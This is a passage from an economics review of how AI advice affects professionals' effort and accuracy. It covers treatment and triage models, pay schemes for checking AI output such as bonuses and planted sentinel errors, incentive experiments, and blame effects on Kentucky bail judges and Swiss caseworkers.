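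Boyacı and colleagues also show that a machine can reduce total errors while increasing errors of one kind. Suppose 5% of patients have a condition, and a doctor needs to be 90% sure of each diagnosis. Without investigating, she is already 95% sure that any given patient is healthy, so she tells everyone they are healthy and misses 50 cases in 1,000. She then gets a machine that never clears an ill patient and flags 100 patients, half of them ill. She investigates those 100 until she is 90% sure, and ends up with 5 missed cases and 5 false alarms. Total errors fall from 50 to 10, but five healthy people are now wrongly diagnosed, when previously none were. Her effort also rises, since she previously investigated no one.

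The two-state guarantee does not apply to Dell'Acqua's model, in which a more precise algorithm can make a recruiter less accurate even though a candidate is either good or bad. The recruiter can always learn the truth by investigating, but this takes the same effort however sure she already is. If the effort is worthwhile only when it raises her chance of being right by more than 20 percentage points, a score that moves her from 50% to 81% sure makes her stop investigating, and her chance of being right falls from 100% to 81%. Decision quality is therefore perfect when her belief is in the middle of the range and drops suddenly where she stops investigating, so it is not convex in her belief.

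Chen and colleagues' cost formula rules out fixed costs. Under it, the doctor can gather as much or as little information as she likes, and the cost of resolving a doubt falls to zero as the doubt does. This fits reading a patient's file, which she can stop at any page, better than ordering a biopsy, which costs the same however sure she is. The guarantee is therefore weaker where a check must be done in full or not at all.

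### A treatment example with three states

With three possible states, advice can lower decision quality even under Chen and colleagues' assumptions. In their example, a doctor chooses whether to treat a patient. The patient has a mild condition with probability 0.3, and treatment is then worth 1. Treatment is harmful with probability 0.6, and is then worth −3. The condition is severe with probability 0.1, and treatment is then worth 3. Not treating is always worth 0. Entropy measures the effort of acquiring information.

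Without investigating, the doctor would treat nobody, because treating a patient would be worth 0.3 × 1 − 0.6 × 3 + 0.1 × 3 = −1.2 on average. Investigating is worth the effort, and she then treats about 44% of the mild cases, 1% of the patients whom treatment would harm and 86% of the severe cases.

The hospital now introduces an AI that identifies every severe case without error. The doctor treats the patients it identifies. Of the remaining patients, one third have the mild condition, and treatment would harm the other two thirds. Sorting them would gain her at most 1 for each mild case, which no longer justifies the effort, so she stops investigating and treats none of them. The table scales the example to 1,000 patients.

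| | Patients | Value of treating one | Treated without AI | Treated with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 300 | 1 | 133 | 0 |
| Treatment harmful | 600 | −3 | 9 | 0 |
| Severe | 100 | 3 | 86 | 100 |
| Total value of decisions | | | 364 | 300 |

The AI's advice about severe cases is always right, but decision quality falls by 17.6%. Without the AI, a single investigation finds both severe and mild cases, and the chance of finding a severe one is much of the reason to investigate. Once the AI identifies the severe cases, looking for the mild ones alone isn't worth the effort to the professional. The gain from treating 14 more severe cases and avoiding 9 harmful treatments is about 69, which is less than the loss of 133 from leaving 133 mild cases untreated.

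The doctor is still better off. Her investigations used to take effort worth 244, leaving a net value of 120. With the AI, the net value is 300. Whether this is moral hazard depends on how much of the patients' benefit she feels. If she values the outcomes as much as the patients do, the 244 saved in effort more than makes up for the loss of 64 from worse decisions. If the outcomes are worth more than 3.8 times as much to the patients as to her (a share *s* below about 26% in the notation of the insurance example), the loss outweighs the saving.

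Chen and colleagues prove that when entropy measures the cost of effort, advice never lowers the value of decisions net of that cost, and any loss of decision quality comes with a fall in effort. Doctors in this example would therefore welcome the AI, and a survey of their satisfaction would not reveal the harm. Counting the tests they order would be more informative, because the count would fall to zero for patients the AI did not flag.

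Under other measures of effort, AI advice can make even the doctor worse off. Chen and colleagues construct a case with the same treatment values but different starting probabilities, a different AI signal and a quadratic measure of uncertainty. Advice lowers decision quality by 22.5% and the value net of effort by 21.1%. The doctor could still ignore the AI and run the same tests as before, but under the quadratic measure the same test can take more effort from one starting belief than from another. By changing the doctor's belief, advice can therefore increase the effort needed to get further information. The quadratic measure is a less convincing model of medicine, where a blood test takes the same effort whatever the doctor believes.

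Improving the AI can lower decision quality before raising it. Suppose the hospital gradually extends the AI that flags severe cases from some patients to all of them. The total value falls steadily from 364 to 300. If the AI then begins to give some patients a complete diagnosis, the value rises again, returning to 364 once about 21% of patients get one and reaching 600 when all of them do. Chen and colleagues prove that whenever a harmful signal exists, there is a path along which the AI becomes strictly more informative while decision quality first falls and then rises.

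The fall persists if the probabilities and values change slightly. The theorem shows that harmful signals exist in such problems, but not how common they are. Nobody has measured the quantities in this example in a real hospital.

### Attention drawn to routine cases

Advice can also do harm when the professional keeps investigating but turns her attention to the wrong distinctions. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a triage task in which she sorts cases into three urgent categories and one routine category. A right answer is worth 30 for an urgent case and 5 for a routine one. Each urgent category contains 12.7% of cases, and the routine category the other 62%.

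Gathering information takes a lot of effort in this example. Without AI, the professional concentrates on telling the urgent categories apart and never classifies a case as routine. The AI then marks 80% of cases as probably routine, which raises the chance that they are routine to 70%. She now calls 85% of those cases routine and spends much less effort distinguishing the urgent ones among them. The results for 1,000 cases are as follows.

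| | Cases | Value of a right answer | Right without AI | Right with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent categories | 380 | 30 | 153 | 72 |
| Routine category | 620 | 5 | 0 | 480 |
| Total value of decisions | | | 4,594 | 4,567 |

The total value falls by only 0.6%, and the professional saves almost half her effort, so this is a much weaker case of harm than the treatment example. It is still worrying because overall accuracy rises from 15% to 55%. An organisation that counted only right answers would report a large improvement even though the number of correctly classified urgent cases had halved. Chen and colleagues recommend measuring accuracy separately for each category and recording how advice changes the follow-up work on each.

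They also give a test for sorting tasks of this kind when entropy measures the cost. Let w_i be the value of a right answer in category *i*, let λ now stand for the price of information, and let E_i = e^(w_i/λ). Suppose the professional currently considers only the categories in a set *J*, and a change in her beliefs leads her to start considering category *k* as well. Decision quality is convex at that point if

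w_k E_k/(E_k − 1) ≥ [Σ w_i E_i/(E_i − 1)²] / [1 + Σ 1/(E_i − 1)]

where the sums run over the categories in *J*. The left side is what the new category contributes, and the right side is what the others lose when it takes attention away from them. In the triage example, λ is 100 and the two sides are about 102.5 and 103.7. The routine category narrowly fails, which fits the small size of the loss.

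If all categories are equally valuable, the condition holds for any number of them. Advice is then safe, because no category can take attention from a more important one. Boyacı and colleagues' original two-state problem is the smallest example. Chen and colleagues also show that sorting tasks with three categories are always safe, even with unequal values, so this kind of harm requires at least four. The treatment example needs only three states because it is not a sorting task. The doctor has only two actions, and treatment is right for two of the three states.

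Making advice easier to understand does not remove either problem. In an extension of the model, the professional also has to work to interpret the AI's output. In one numerical example, decision quality is 3.71 without advice and 3.47 when interpreting the advice takes no effort. It falls to 3.45 when interpretation takes moderate effort, because she learns less from the AI but still does little investigating of her own. When interpretation takes so much effort that she ignores the AI, decision quality returns to 3.71. A clearer explanation can therefore lead to worse decisions if it causes the professional to stop investigating before she has learned enough from it.

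### When the professional is mistaken

These results all assume that the professional knows how common each state is and how reliable the AI is, and that she gathers exactly the information that is best for her. If she overrates the AI, like the earlier radiologist who believed a 75% accurate AI was 85% accurate, she may stop investigating too early and lose accuracy even in a two-state problem.

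Too little trust is less dangerous in this setting. Boyacı and colleagues model a distrustful user whose belief after the machine's signal lies somewhere between her original belief and the one the signal justifies. They find that the machine never lowers her accuracy, though it may increase her effort, because she keeps investigating cases that the signal should have settled. It can also increase the number of cases she misses, but never together with the number of false alarms. In their proof, they evaluate her decisions using her own partly updated beliefs instead of the true probabilities, so the result is less conclusive for a distrustful user than for one who knows the machine's error rates. The proof does not cover users who trust the machine too much.

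A professional can also know how accurate the AI is and still combine its output wrongly with her own findings. Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time, and so is the radiologist after a glance. If their errors were unrelated, they would be right 94% of the time when they agreed (0.8²/(0.8² + 0.2²)). But if both judge by the same shadow on the scan, they always agree and the true figure is still 80%. A radiologist who needs to be 90% sure and overlooks this will stop examining the scan at 80%, believing she has reached 94%. Economists call this mistake correlation neglect, and Chen and colleagues cite research on radiologists among the work on it.

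Accurate information about the AI would help the radiologist who overrates it, and training might help the one who counts the same evidence twice. The doctor in the treatment example has no mistaken belief to correct, but her decisions would improve if the outcomes mattered more to her. If her stakes doubled while the cost of information stayed the same, she would resume investigating the patients whom the AI does not flag, and the total value with the AI would rise from 300 to about 505. That is well above the original 364, but she would reach about 533 without the AI at the same doubled stakes.

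## Paying for careful checking

A hospital that wants its radiologist to check the AI's readings could pay her for each correct decision. Under the acceptance condition, a large enough reward makes checking worthwhile for her. But the reward has to grow as the AI improves, because checking changes the outcome only when the AI has made a mistake.

### The size of the bonus

Suppose the AI errs with probability ε, and a check catches an error with probability *q*. A check then turns a wrong decision into a right one with probability ε*q*. If the effort of checking is equivalent to a loss of *c* dollars and the hospital pays a bonus *R* for each right decision, the radiologist checks when

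*R*ε*q* ≥ *c*, or *R* ≥ *c*/(ε*q*)

With *c* = 2 and *q* = 0.8, she needs $25 per correct decision when the AI errs in 10% of cases, $250 when it errs in 1%, and $2,500 when it errs in 0.1%.

Most of this money rewards the AI's accuracy. If the AI's error rate is 1%, she would earn the bonus in 99% of cases without checking and in 99.8% with checking. The hospital therefore pays $250 almost every time for a check that takes $2 worth of effort.

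| AI's error rate | Smallest bonus that works | Errors caught in 10,000 cases | Bonuses paid per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $25 | 800 | $306 |
| 1% | $250 | 80 | $31,188 |
| 0.1% | $2,500 | 8 | $3.1 million |

The hospital could recover some of the money by cutting her salary, or it could fine her for errors instead of paying a bonus. A fine of $250 per error gives her the same reason to check as a bonus of $250 per right decision, and a radiologist who checks would pay only 50 cents per case on average. But the fine must also grow as the AI improves, to $2,500 at an error rate of 0.1%, and a radiologist who checked carefully but was unlucky would owe it too. Few employees would accept such terms, and the hospital could not collect more than the radiologist has.

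### The contracting paradox

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School call this problem the human–AI contracting paradox. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* explains that an employer may rationally give up on combining people with a good AI even when the combination would make the best decisions. The employer may delay adopting the better AI, let the AI decide alone and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged.

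The bonus formula shows why a hospital might skip checking or prefer a less accurate AI. Suppose an error does $10,000 of harm and the AI errs in 1% of cases. If the AI decides alone, the expected harm is $100 per case. A careful check would take $2 worth of effort and reduce the expected harm to $20, but the hospital would have to pay about $250 in bonuses to get it, so it does better without the check. If the law required a genuine check, the hospital would prefer a worse AI. Bonuses and remaining harm would total $142 per case with an AI that errs in 4% of cases, compared with about $270 with the one that errs in 1%.

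The problem shrinks when people can tell where the AI is likely to fail. Wharton recommends AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others. If an AI that is wrong on 1% of scans made all its errors within a recognisable 5% of them, it would be wrong on a fifth of that group. A bonus of $12.50 would be enough to get the radiologist to check those scans, and the other 95% could go unchecked.

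### Incentive collapse

A more elaborate payment rule might seem to offer a way out. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove that rules based only on the accuracy of the final answers have the same weakness. Their worker chooses an effort *e* between 0 and 1 and catches an AI error with probability *q*(*e*). If the AI errs with probability *p*, the final answer is right with probability

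1 − *p*(1 − *q*(*e*))

The worker never spoils a right answer in this model, and the employer cannot pay her a negative amount.

If pay rises by a fixed amount for each right answer and the worker does not mind risk, keeping her effort above a given level costs at least *C*/*p* per task, where the constant *C* depends on that level. Bastani and Cachon's result is a special case of this bound. Random spot checks don't lower the cost, because a worker whose answers count toward her pay only one time in ten needs ten times the reward for each right answer that counts.

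A second theorem covers every rule under which more right answers never reduce pay, including bonuses for reaching a target and comparisons with other workers' answers. Expected pay must then be at least

μ⁻¹(*C* log(1/*p*))

where μ is the worker's utility from money and μ⁻¹ converts utility back into money. If she does not mind risk, this minimum triples as the error rate falls from 10% to 0.1%, while the minimum for straight-line pay grows a hundredfold. It still has no upper limit, which is why Yin and colleagues speak of incentive collapse.

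This analysis assumes a worker with a given number of tasks, but an employer who can pool more tasks as the AI improves may be able to pay less per case. Suppose the AI errs in 0.1% of cases and the hospital pays one lump sum if all of the next 1,000 decisions are right. About $4,430 is enough to make the radiologist check every case, at an expected cost of about $3.60 per case instead of $2,500. In practice, however, the hospital has to establish the truth in all 1,000 cases. A radiologist who checks everything still misses the bonus 18% of the time, and once she knows of one error she has no reason to check the rest.

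### Paying for planted errors

Yin and colleagues propose paying for performance on *sentinel* tasks, in which the AI's output is deliberately wrong and the employer already knows the right answer. Each task is a sentinel with probability ρ. The worker earns a bonus *b* for every sentinel she answers correctly. She knows ρ and *b*, but not which tasks are sentinels, so she has to choose her effort before she can tell. She works until

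ρμ(*b*)*q*′(*e*) = *c*′(*e*)

The left side is what a little more effort adds to her expected reward, and the right side is what it adds to her burden. The AI's error rate appears on neither side, so the theorem guarantees some effort on every task, however accurate the AI becomes.

In the radiologist example, if the hospital plants errors in 5% of cases, it must offer a bonus of 2/(0.05 × 0.8) = $50. It pays the bonus in 4% of cases, an average of $2 per case, which equals the value of her effort. These amounts are the same whether the AI errs in 10% of cases or in 0.1%.

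The saving comes mainly from paying for corrections instead of right answers. A bounty on each natural error she corrected would also cost $2 per case on average. But with the most accurate AI, the bounty would be $2,500 and she could earn it in only 8 cases out of 10,000, so she might sensibly ignore it. Planting errors makes the bounties smaller and more frequent, and the hospital doesn't have to wait for a biopsy to learn who was right.

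The employer needs a supply of sentinels with known answers. It also needs either control over what the AI displays or a stock of cases that the AI gets wrong. It does not need to know the AI's error rate, but to obtain a particular level of effort, it must know how burdensome checking is and how many errors a given level of effort catches. Yin and colleagues assume that the relationship between effort and errors caught is known and is the same for all workers.

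Sentinels also have to look like ordinary cases. An employer can alter a correct output or reuse a real past mistake that somebody corrected. Past mistakes are more realistic but limited in number. Another advantage of using them in medicine is that missing one harms no current patient.

Audits can take up a substantial share of the work. Yin and colleagues derive the best audit rate for an employer who pays people to label data and checks their work with sentinel tasks, which yield no new labels. If the fixed payment is 1 per task, full effort is equivalent to a loss of 0.5, and sentinels cost almost nothing to make, their formula gives a rate of 24% for a bonus of 3 and 9% for a bonus of 10.

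The model also leaves out an obvious way to cheat. When the only possible answers are "cancer" and "no cancer", a radiologist could get every sentinel right without looking at a scan by reversing every AI reading. To prevent this, an employer would also have to penalise needless overrides on ordinary cases.

The only tests so far used simulated workers. Yin and colleagues used data from an opinion survey and a set of protein data, and assumed that a worker who puts in effort *e* catches a share *e* of the errors and bears a burden of *e*²/2. Their scheme reached a given statistical precision with about 80% less money on the survey and 70% less on the protein data. Those savings depend on people responding to the bonus as the model assumes.

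### Authority as a motive

Employers can also motivate a professional by letting her decide. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) models a choice among options whose values nobody knows at first. The employer's favourite is worth *B* to the employer and β*b* to the professional. Her own favourite is worth *b* to her and α*B* to the employer, where α and β are at most 1. If she exerts effort *e*, she learns the values with probability *e*. The AI learns them with probability *E* and then recommends the employer's favourite. If neither learns the values, whoever decides chooses a neutral option worth 0.

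When the professional has authority, she takes her favourite if she has found it and otherwise follows the AI. When the AI has authority, its choice stands whenever it has one, and her findings count only when it has none. If *g*(*e*) is the burden of her effort, she works until

(1 − *E*β)*b* = *g*′(*e*) under her own authority

(1 − *E*)*b* = *g*′(*e*) under the AI's authority

The left side is at least as large in the first case as in the second, so she works at least as hard when she decides as she does under the other arrangement. A better AI reduces her effort under both.

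The table applies these equations with *B* = 1, *b* = 0.8, α = 0.9, β = 0.5 and *g*(*e*) = *e*²/2.

| AI finds the principal's favourite | Her effort if she decides | Value to principal | Her effort if the AI decides | Value to principal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% of the time | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| 20% | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| 40% | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.66 |
| 60% | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.32 | 0.72 |
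| 80% | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| 100% | 0.40 | 0.96 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Here the principal does better by leaving the decision to the professional unless the AI succeeds at least about 88% of the time. A weaker AI is worse than none because its answers don't make up for the professional's lost effort. For this reason, Athey and colleagues argue for sometimes choosing a less reliable algorithm than the technology allows.

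Their argument depends on a conflict of interest. If β = 1, the professional likes the principal's favourite as much as her own, the two equations are identical, and authority does not increase her effort. Authority motivates her only because she can use what she learns to get her way, and the principal is worse off whenever she does. The argument fits a hiring manager with firm ideas about candidates better than a radiologist who, like the hospital, wants the right diagnosis.

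Athey and colleagues show that a principal may gain from an "antagonistic" AI, which sometimes recommends options the professional dislikes to make her work harder to avoid relying on it. The principal gains only if those options are much worse for the professional than for the principal. In a hospital or a court, someone would still suffer the consequences of a bad recommendation whenever the professional found nothing better.

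The paper is theoretical and was released as a working paper in 2020. Dell'Acqua's recruiter experiment gives some support to the claim about less reliable algorithms. He reports that recruiters with the better algorithm were less accurate, though their share of correct decisions was only about 1 percentage point lower.

### When adequate work becomes easier

In the bonus formula, AI weakens incentives by making an unchecked answer more accurate. *Toward a Bad Job Economy* (Fahn, Li and Sun, 2026), a discussion paper from the labour-economics network IZA@LISER, adds that AI may reduce the effort needed for adequate work more than the effort needed for careful work. A chatbot can draft a passable report in seconds, but checking whether it is right takes nearly as long as before.

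In their model, careful work always succeeds, while adequate work succeeds with probability *r*. The employer sees only the result and cannot pay less than zero. To make careful work worthwhile, it must pay for success at least

(burden of careful work − burden of adequate work)/(1 − *r*)

This has the same structure as the bonus formula, since 1 − *r* is the error rate of someone who makes little effort. Pay therefore has to rise if AI makes adequate work more successful or widens the gap between the two burdens.

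Suppose success is worth 9 to the employer and adequate work succeeds 60% of the time. Careful work burdens the worker by 3 and adequate work by 1, and the worker could get 1.5 elsewhere. AI then cuts the burden of careful work to 2.5 and that of adequate work to 0.2.

| | Careful work before AI | Careful work with AI | Adequate work with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 5 | 5.75 | 1.7 |
| Employer's profit | 4 | 3.25 | 3.7 |
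| Worker's pay minus burden | 2 | 3.25 | 1.5 |
| Total | 6 | 6.5 | 5.2 |

Careful work with AI would create the most value, but the employer earns more by paying a low fixed wage and settling for adequate work that doesn't require judgement. Both the employer and its staff end up worse off than they were before AI. The employer would prefer to keep AI out, but Fahn and colleagues point out that staff can use chatbots on their own and employers struggle to stop them.

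This argument depends on which burden AI reduces more. Fahn and colleagues base their assumption on studies of work such as writing and customer support, in which AI helped weaker performers most. That evidence is indirect because the studies did not measure the effort of careful checking. An AI that marks the suspicious part of a scan could make a thorough reading much easier. If it narrowed the gap between the two burdens, careful work would cost less to obtain.

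### A bonus for working without the AI

Holstein and colleagues designed a bonus θ for people who solve a case themselves and get it right. With this bonus, a rational person accepts the AI's answer when

P_AI ≥ P_H + (θP_H − λ)/(γ + β)

where λ is again the burden of doing the work and γ + β the stakes. Setting θ = λ/P_H makes the last term zero, so she accepts only when the AI is at least as likely to be right as she is. For the earlier radiologist, with λ = 2 and P_H = 0.90, the bonus is about 2.22. It does not grow with the AI's accuracy, because it rewards her only if she does the work. But the employer has to be able to tell whether she did.

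They tested the idea on 180 people recruited online, 60 per group, who had five minutes to identify objects in 30 distorted images. For each image, participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence, then either accepted the answer or solved the image themselves. One group earned 6 pence per right answer. A second earned 3 pence plus a 3-pence bonus for any image they solved correctly themselves. A third earned 3 pence plus a 6-pence bonus available only where the AI's confidence was low. Everyone could earn at most £1.80.

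| | No bonus | Bonus on every image | Bonus where AI confidence was low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Right answers | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Right answers where people usually beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Chose to solve, then gave the AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |
| Images completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

The bonuses sharply reduced how often participants accepted the AI's answers, but much of the independent work was apparently fake. Many participants chose to solve an image and then entered the answer the AI had just shown them. Some of these matches must be honest agreement, but participants wrote that they chose to solve images for the money even when they agreed with the AI.

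The targeted bonus looks better, because accuracy rose most on the images where people usually beat the AI. However, the evidence for a gain in accuracy is weaker than the reported p-values suggest. The overall difference from the group without a bonus was less than a tenth of a standard deviation (*d* = 0.09). In an ordinary comparison of two groups of 60, a difference of that size gives a *t*-statistic of about 0.5, and significance requires about 2. Holstein and colleagues report 5.0 after weighting participants by the precision of their results, which seems to treat the sample as far larger than it was. By the same rough calculation, the 7-point gain on the images where people usually beat the AI could also be due to chance, but the fall in acceptance is too large for chance to explain.

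The targeted bonus also slowed people down. Multiplying accuracy by the number of images completed gives roughly 15.4 right answers per person with the targeted bonus, against 16.3 without any bonus. An employer with a queue of cases might therefore prefer not to offer it.

### Three ways of paying medical students

In *Overcoming Medical Overuse with AI Assistance*, Wang, Wei and Xue (2024) tested the effects of pay on 120 medical students in Wuhan. The students answered 20 prescribing questions from China's licensing exam. Each question had one correct drug out of five, but students could choose two, which counted as overtreatment. They answered alone, then saw advice from ChatGPT 4.0 and could change their answer. A random draw decided whether the first or final answer counted for payment.

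The students' choices also determined a donation to a charity for sick children, which stood in for the patient's benefit. It was 8 yuan for the right drug alone, 6 for the right drug plus a wrong one, 2 for one wrong drug and nothing for two. Students were paid in one of three ways, with 40 in each group:

- Flat pay was 3 yuan per question, whatever the answer.
- Progressive pay was 2 yuan for choosing one drug and 4 for choosing two.
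- Regressive pay followed the patient's benefit, at 6, 4.5, 1.5 and 0 yuan.

The table gives the results before and after the AI's advice.

| | Flat | Progressive | Regressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose two drugs | 24% → 16% | 58% → 43% | 26% → 10% |
| Chose only the right drug | 41% → 64% | 24% → 45% | 48% → 69% |
| Patient's benefit per question (yuan) | 4.89 → 6.32 | 4.87 → 6.09 | 5.45 → 6.46 |
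| Student's pay per question (yuan) | 3.00 → 3.00 | 3.16 → 2.86 | 4.21 → 4.86 |

When a second drug earned the students more, they prescribed it more than twice as often as under flat pay, and the AI's advice only partly corrected this. Wang and colleagues emphasise that advice reduced overtreatment most under regressive pay, by 62%, though the difference from flat pay is only marginally significant (p < 0.1).

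The more striking result for an employer is that accuracy pay added little once students had the advice. Before they had it, regressive pay gave patients 0.56 yuan more per question than flat pay and cost 1.21 yuan more. Afterwards, the gain to patients fell to 0.14 yuan and the extra cost rose to 1.86 yuan. This is expected from the bonus formula, because students who followed good advice now collected most of the reward for accuracy. The exact costs depend on the pay rates Wang and colleagues chose, and an employer could lower all the rates.

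The students may not have improved much on the AI's answers either. ChatGPT correctly answered about 74% of the exam questions that Wang and colleagues gave it. If that rate held for these 20 questions, students who copied its answer every time would have earned patients about 6.4 yuan per question, about as much as the best-paid group earned them.

The experiment provides little evidence on whether AI advice reduces people's own effort, because every student had to answer before seeing the advice. Wang and colleagues measured students' choices but not the time they spent or the information they gathered, so they cannot show whether paying for accuracy made anyone check the AI's reasoning more carefully.

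### Salaried professionals

Few radiologists, judges or caseworkers earn a bonus for each correct decision. Holstein and colleagues acknowledge that fixed salaries make their scheme harder to apply, though they consider medical diagnosis and legal review promising because organisations log individual decisions and can often observe the outcomes later. How people respond to a few pence for naming a blurred object is also a poor guide to how a doctor would respond to a change in her contract.

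Career prospects can motivate careful checking in place of a bonus. Huang and colleagues assume that institutions judge workers by outcomes, as an annual appraisal might. But appraisals become less informative as the AI improves. Suppose a radiologist reads 5,000 scans a year with an AI that errs on 0.1% of them. If she checks every scan, she leaves one error on average, and if she checks none, she leaves five. If only one error in five is discovered, more than a third of the radiologists who check nothing will have no discovered errors that year. The risk of reputational damage from a single notorious error is a separate incentive and may be much stronger.

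Ethical motives can also replace a bonus, but their effect depends on what the professional cares about. If she cares about outcomes and would give up $300 of her own money to prevent an error, she will check without a bonus when the AI errs in 1% of cases, because the formula requires only $250. At 0.1% it requires $2,500, and she stops checking. Concern for patients therefore keeps her checking for longer as the AI improves, but not indefinitely. If she instead feels a duty to examine every scan properly, and would feel more than $2 worse for skipping one, she will keep checking however rarely the AI errs.

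The students in Wang and colleagues' study seem to have had some motive of this kind. Under flat pay they earned nothing extra for being right, yet before seeing any advice they chose the right drug and no others 41% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from picking one drug at random. They may have cared about the donation to sick children, or simply wanted to do well on exam questions. The study didn't test whether either motive would last through years of checking an AI that was nearly always right.

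Wharton asserts that professional norms alone will not keep people attentive when AI rarely fails, but cites no measurements of professionals at work. Fahn and colleagues treat low effort as the amount that intrinsic motivation alone might produce, but this does not establish how much that is in a given profession. Working with AI could also change people's intrinsic motivation. Holstein and colleagues cite research by Wu and others in which collaborating with AI improved performance but weakened that motivation.

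Planted errors may suit salaried staff better than bonuses for right answers, because an employer can use them without changing anyone's pay. A hospital could add old scans with known errors to the worklist, much as X-ray security screening inserts fictional threats, and include the results in appraisals. But radiologists might put their effort into spotting test cases and neglect work that no test measures, such as calling the referring doctor.

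## How blame and supervision change effort

Nearly all professionals answer to someone, such as a supervisor, a court or the public, even if they get no bonus for right decisions. These observers usually see only how a case turned out, but an algorithm's output gives them something to compare the result with.

Recommendations and predictions affect blame differently. A professional who follows an algorithm's recommendation can point to it if the case goes badly, which can give her less reason to check it. If the algorithm predicted a good outcome, she can't easily blame a poor result on the difficulty of the case. That can give her more reason to work on cases where a poor result would look bad, which may not be the cases that need her most.

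### Bail judges in Kentucky

After an arrest in Kentucky, a court officer phones a judge and describes the case, and the judge decides within minutes whether the defendant must post money to leave jail. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) studied about 131,000 of these decisions from March 2011 to June 2013. Throughout that period, officers used the same checklist to predict whether a defendant would miss court or be arrested again. The checklist added up points, mostly for criminal history, and classed scores of 0 to 5 as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. Officers could tell the judge the risk level but did not give the score.

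In June 2011 a new law recommended that judges release low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. Judges could override the recommendation by giving a reason as brief as "flight risk." The algorithm's checklist did not change. If judges had used the algorithm only for information, the recommendation should have made little difference, because they could already see the risk levels.

Among low- and moderate-risk defendants, the rate of release without money bail was initially 31%. It rose by 15 percentage points relative to the rate for high-risk defendants, for whom the law made no recommendation. The recommendation probably caused only part of this increase, because the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which some may previously have ignored.

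Albright compared defendants just below and just above the line between moderate and high risk. After the law took effect, those just below it were 12.7 percentage points more likely to be released without money bail. The gap was already 6.5 points before the law, because of the "moderate" label and differences in past felony convictions. The recommendation accounts for the remaining 6.2 points, or at least 4.6 after an adjustment for judges who had not been using the risk levels. Since only 16% of defendants just above the line were released without money bail, the recommendation increased lenient decisions in these marginal cases by 30–40%.

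The effect also appears where judges could have learned almost nothing new from the risk level. Misdemeanour defendants with no risk factors were obviously low risk, yet their rate of release without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

Albright's explanation is that the recommendation reduced judges' liability, meaning public blame rather than the risk of being sued. A judge looks bad when someone she released misses court or is arrested again. If she can say that she followed the legislature's recommendation, some of the blame shifts to the legislature. Albright did not measure blame, but cites anecdotes that fit this account, including New York judges who said that the law had forced them to release people. Judges might also have released more people out of respect for the legislature's wishes, or because release required no stated reason.

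The study does not show whether judges also worked less, because the data do not include how long they spent on each call or what they asked. The acceptance condition suggests why they might have. The earlier radiologist with stakes of 50 chose to read the scan herself. With those stakes split equally between reward and penalty, reading is worth 18 to her and accepting the AI's answer is worth 17.5. If the hospital then halves the blame for errors made in agreement with the AI, accepting is worth about 19.4 and reading at most 19.25, so she stops reading even though her skill and the AI's are unchanged.

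### The cost of a wrong override

According to Albright, following a recommendation reduces the blame for an error. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, instead model the blame as increasing when someone departs from a recommendation. They suggest that a wrong override might trigger an audit or a public backlash, or feel worse to the person who made it.

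Their judge wants to release defendants who will behave and detain those who will not. Let *D* be the harm from detaining someone who would have behaved, and *M* the harm from releasing someone who then offends or fails to appear. Without an algorithm, she releases a defendant if the risk of misconduct is at most

*D*/(*D* + *M*)

If she releases someone against a recommendation to detain and it goes wrong, she suffers an additional loss *x*. If she detains someone against a recommendation to release and he would have behaved, she suffers an additional loss *z*. The highest risk at which she will release someone is then

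*D*/(*D* + *M* + *x*) when the algorithm recommends detention

(*D* + *z*)/(*D* + *M* + *z*) when the algorithm recommends release

With *D* = 1 and *M* = 4, the judge releases anyone whose risk is at most 20% when she decides without a recommendation. If an error feels twice as bad when it goes against the recommendation (*x* = 4 and *z* = 1), the limit falls to 11% when the algorithm recommends detention and rises to 33% when it recommends release. If she puts the risk between 11% and 33% after taking the recommendation into account, she follows the recommendation, so private information that leaves her estimate within that range doesn't affect her decision.

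McLaughlin and Spiess assume that the judge gets her private information without effort. If she has to work for it, the extra blame also affects how hard she tries to get it. Suppose the algorithm recommends detention and she puts the risk at 25%. A phone call to the defendant's employer would change her estimate to either 15% or 35%. With the ordinary limit of 20%, the call could change her decision, because she would release the defendant at 15%. If the extra blame lowers the limit to 11%, she would detain him whatever the employer said, so she has no reason to call.

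The opposite happens when she is about to override. If she puts the risk at 10%, she intends to release the defendant despite the recommendation. A call that would change her estimate to 5% or 15% makes no difference under the 20% limit. Under the 11% limit, however, an estimate of 15% would lead her to follow the recommendation, so the call might prevent an error that would look especially bad. Extra blame for wrong overrides can therefore make a judge less likely to check before following a recommendation and more likely to check before overriding one. If an organisation audited only overrides, its staff would probably document those well and scrutinise their other decisions little.

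McLaughlin and Spiess suggest giving a recommendation less often when wrongly overriding it would be especially harmful to the professional, and giving none when the algorithm's prediction is uncertain. The judge would then return to her ordinary 20% limit in the cases where her own information matters most. Their argument is theoretical, and the size of the extra loss in any real court or hospital is unknown.

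### Job seekers in Fribourg

When an algorithm gives a prediction but no recommendation, professionals cannot defend a decision by saying they followed its instruction. Arni and Körtner (2026), in *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment*, analyse a field experiment from 2013–14 in the Swiss canton of Fribourg, where the public employment service used an algorithm to predict how long each newly registered job seeker would stay unemployed. The service wanted caseworkers to identify people at risk of long-term unemployment early and give them more help.

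At the first meeting, the caseworker answered questions about the job seeker's motivation, self-confidence and applications, and recorded how long she expected him to be unemployed. The algorithm combined her answers with administrative records to make a prediction for every job seeker, but she saw the prediction in only a random half of her cases. The analysis covers 3,183 job seekers and 86 caseworkers.

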